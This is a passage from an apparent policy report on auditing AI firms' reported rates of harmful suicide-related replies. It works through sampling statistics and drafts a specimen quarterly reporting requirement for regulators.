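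The default should also apply during disputes. At the nuclear plants GAO reviewed, the NRC took between 24 and more than 200 days to settle the colour rating of a serious finding, partly because operators worked hard to avoid a white one. Extra inspections could not start until the rating was settled. An AI firm that releases a new model every few months could dispute a figure until the model had been replaced.

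### Auditing a reported rate

An auditor has to check separately whether the firm drew its sample fairly and whether it labelled the sample correctly. For the invented firm, an audit could go as follows:

1. The firm gives the auditor a list of identifiers for every conversation in the quarter. The auditor compares the total with an independent record, such as server logs, to see whether any traffic is missing.
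2. The auditor reruns the firm's random draw from the same list with the same starting number. The result should be exactly the conversations that the firm labelled.
3. The auditor draws a new random sample, using a starting number that the firm could not have known.
4. The auditor's reviewers label the new sample mixed with some of the firm's old one, without seeing the firm's labels.
5. The auditor compares the two sets of labels on the old conversations, then compares the rates in the old and new samples.

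Mengesha and colleagues checked their own search tool in a similar way. They randomly sampled incidents that the tool had labelled as full matches, partial matches and non-matches, then shuffled them and gave them to people with the tool's labels hidden.

The auditor can use the 3/n rule to decide how much relabelling is enough. Suppose the firm labelled 12,500 flagged conversations and marked 95 replies as harmful. The auditor relabels all 95 and a random 3,000 of the other 12,405. If none of the 3,000 is harmful, the firm probably missed no more than 12, so its estimate of about 450 harmful replies a week in flagged conversations is at most about 13% too low. If six of them are harmful, the firm missed about 25, and the estimate rises to about 565.

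The new sample is a weaker check for the same effort. Reviewers should find about 23 harmful replies among 3,000 new flagged conversations, but chance could put the number anywhere from about 14 to 32. The auditor would usually notice if the firm had hidden half of its harmful replies, but probably not if it had hidden a tenth. Rerunning the original draw takes almost no effort and would reveal even a single swapped conversation, as long as the list of conversations is complete.

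### A specimen requirement

The example below applies these rules to the invented service. Its limits are policy choices that a regulator could set differently. It requires 67,000 unflagged conversations instead of 60,000 to allow for reviewers who miss one harmful reply in ten. The labelling would take about five full-time reviewers.

If its reviewers label correctly, the firm should report a rate of about 5% in flagged conversations, with an interval of 4% to 6%, and would have to act. It would also have roughly a one in four chance of finding a harmful reply among the unflagged conversations, even though these contain only 50 such replies a week. The specimen therefore allows a second sample. With it, a firm with 500 such replies a week has a just under 6% chance of passing, up from about 5%.

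Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the operator reports on harmful replies about suicide, stating the total number of conversations and listing any traffic it could not sample. A relevant conversation is one in which the user shows signs of suicidal intent, and a harmful reply is one that describes a method of suicide or encourages an attempt. If the regulator changes its labelling guide, the operator labels one quarter's sample under both versions. The operator draws 12,500 flagged and 67,000 unflagged conversations at random from the whole quarter. A second reviewer, without seeing the first reviewer's labels, labels every conversation the first marks as harmful and a random 5% of the rest. The operator reports, with 95% intervals, the number of relevant conversations, the share of flagged relevant conversations with a harmful reply, and the upper bound on harmful replies in unflagged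 conversations. The data are adequate if the operator could sample at least 95% of its traffic, reviewers could label at least 98% of the conversations drawn, kappa between reviewers is at least 0.6, and reviewers notice at least 90 of 100 known harmful replies that the regulator has mixed into the sample. The interval for the share in flagged conversations must also be no wider than 2.5 percentage points, and the upper bound for unflagged conversations must be no more than 500 a week. If reviewers find a harmful reply in an unflagged conversation, the operator labels another 67,000 and calculates the bound from both samples. If the whole interval for the share in flagged conversations is above 3%, the operator sends the regulator a plan within 30 days and measures the rate again after making changes. If the interval includes 3%, the operator labels another 12,500 flagged conversations. If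 the data are inadequate, the public register shows the figure as "unknown" and the regulator assumes the worst value in the interval. After two such quarters in a row, the regulator appoints an auditor at the operator's expense. An auditor redraws and relabels part of the sample at least once a year. Whatever the quarterly figures are, the operator separately and immediately reports any injury that somebody has linked to a reply. This requirement ends after three years unless a study of injuries supports its renewal.
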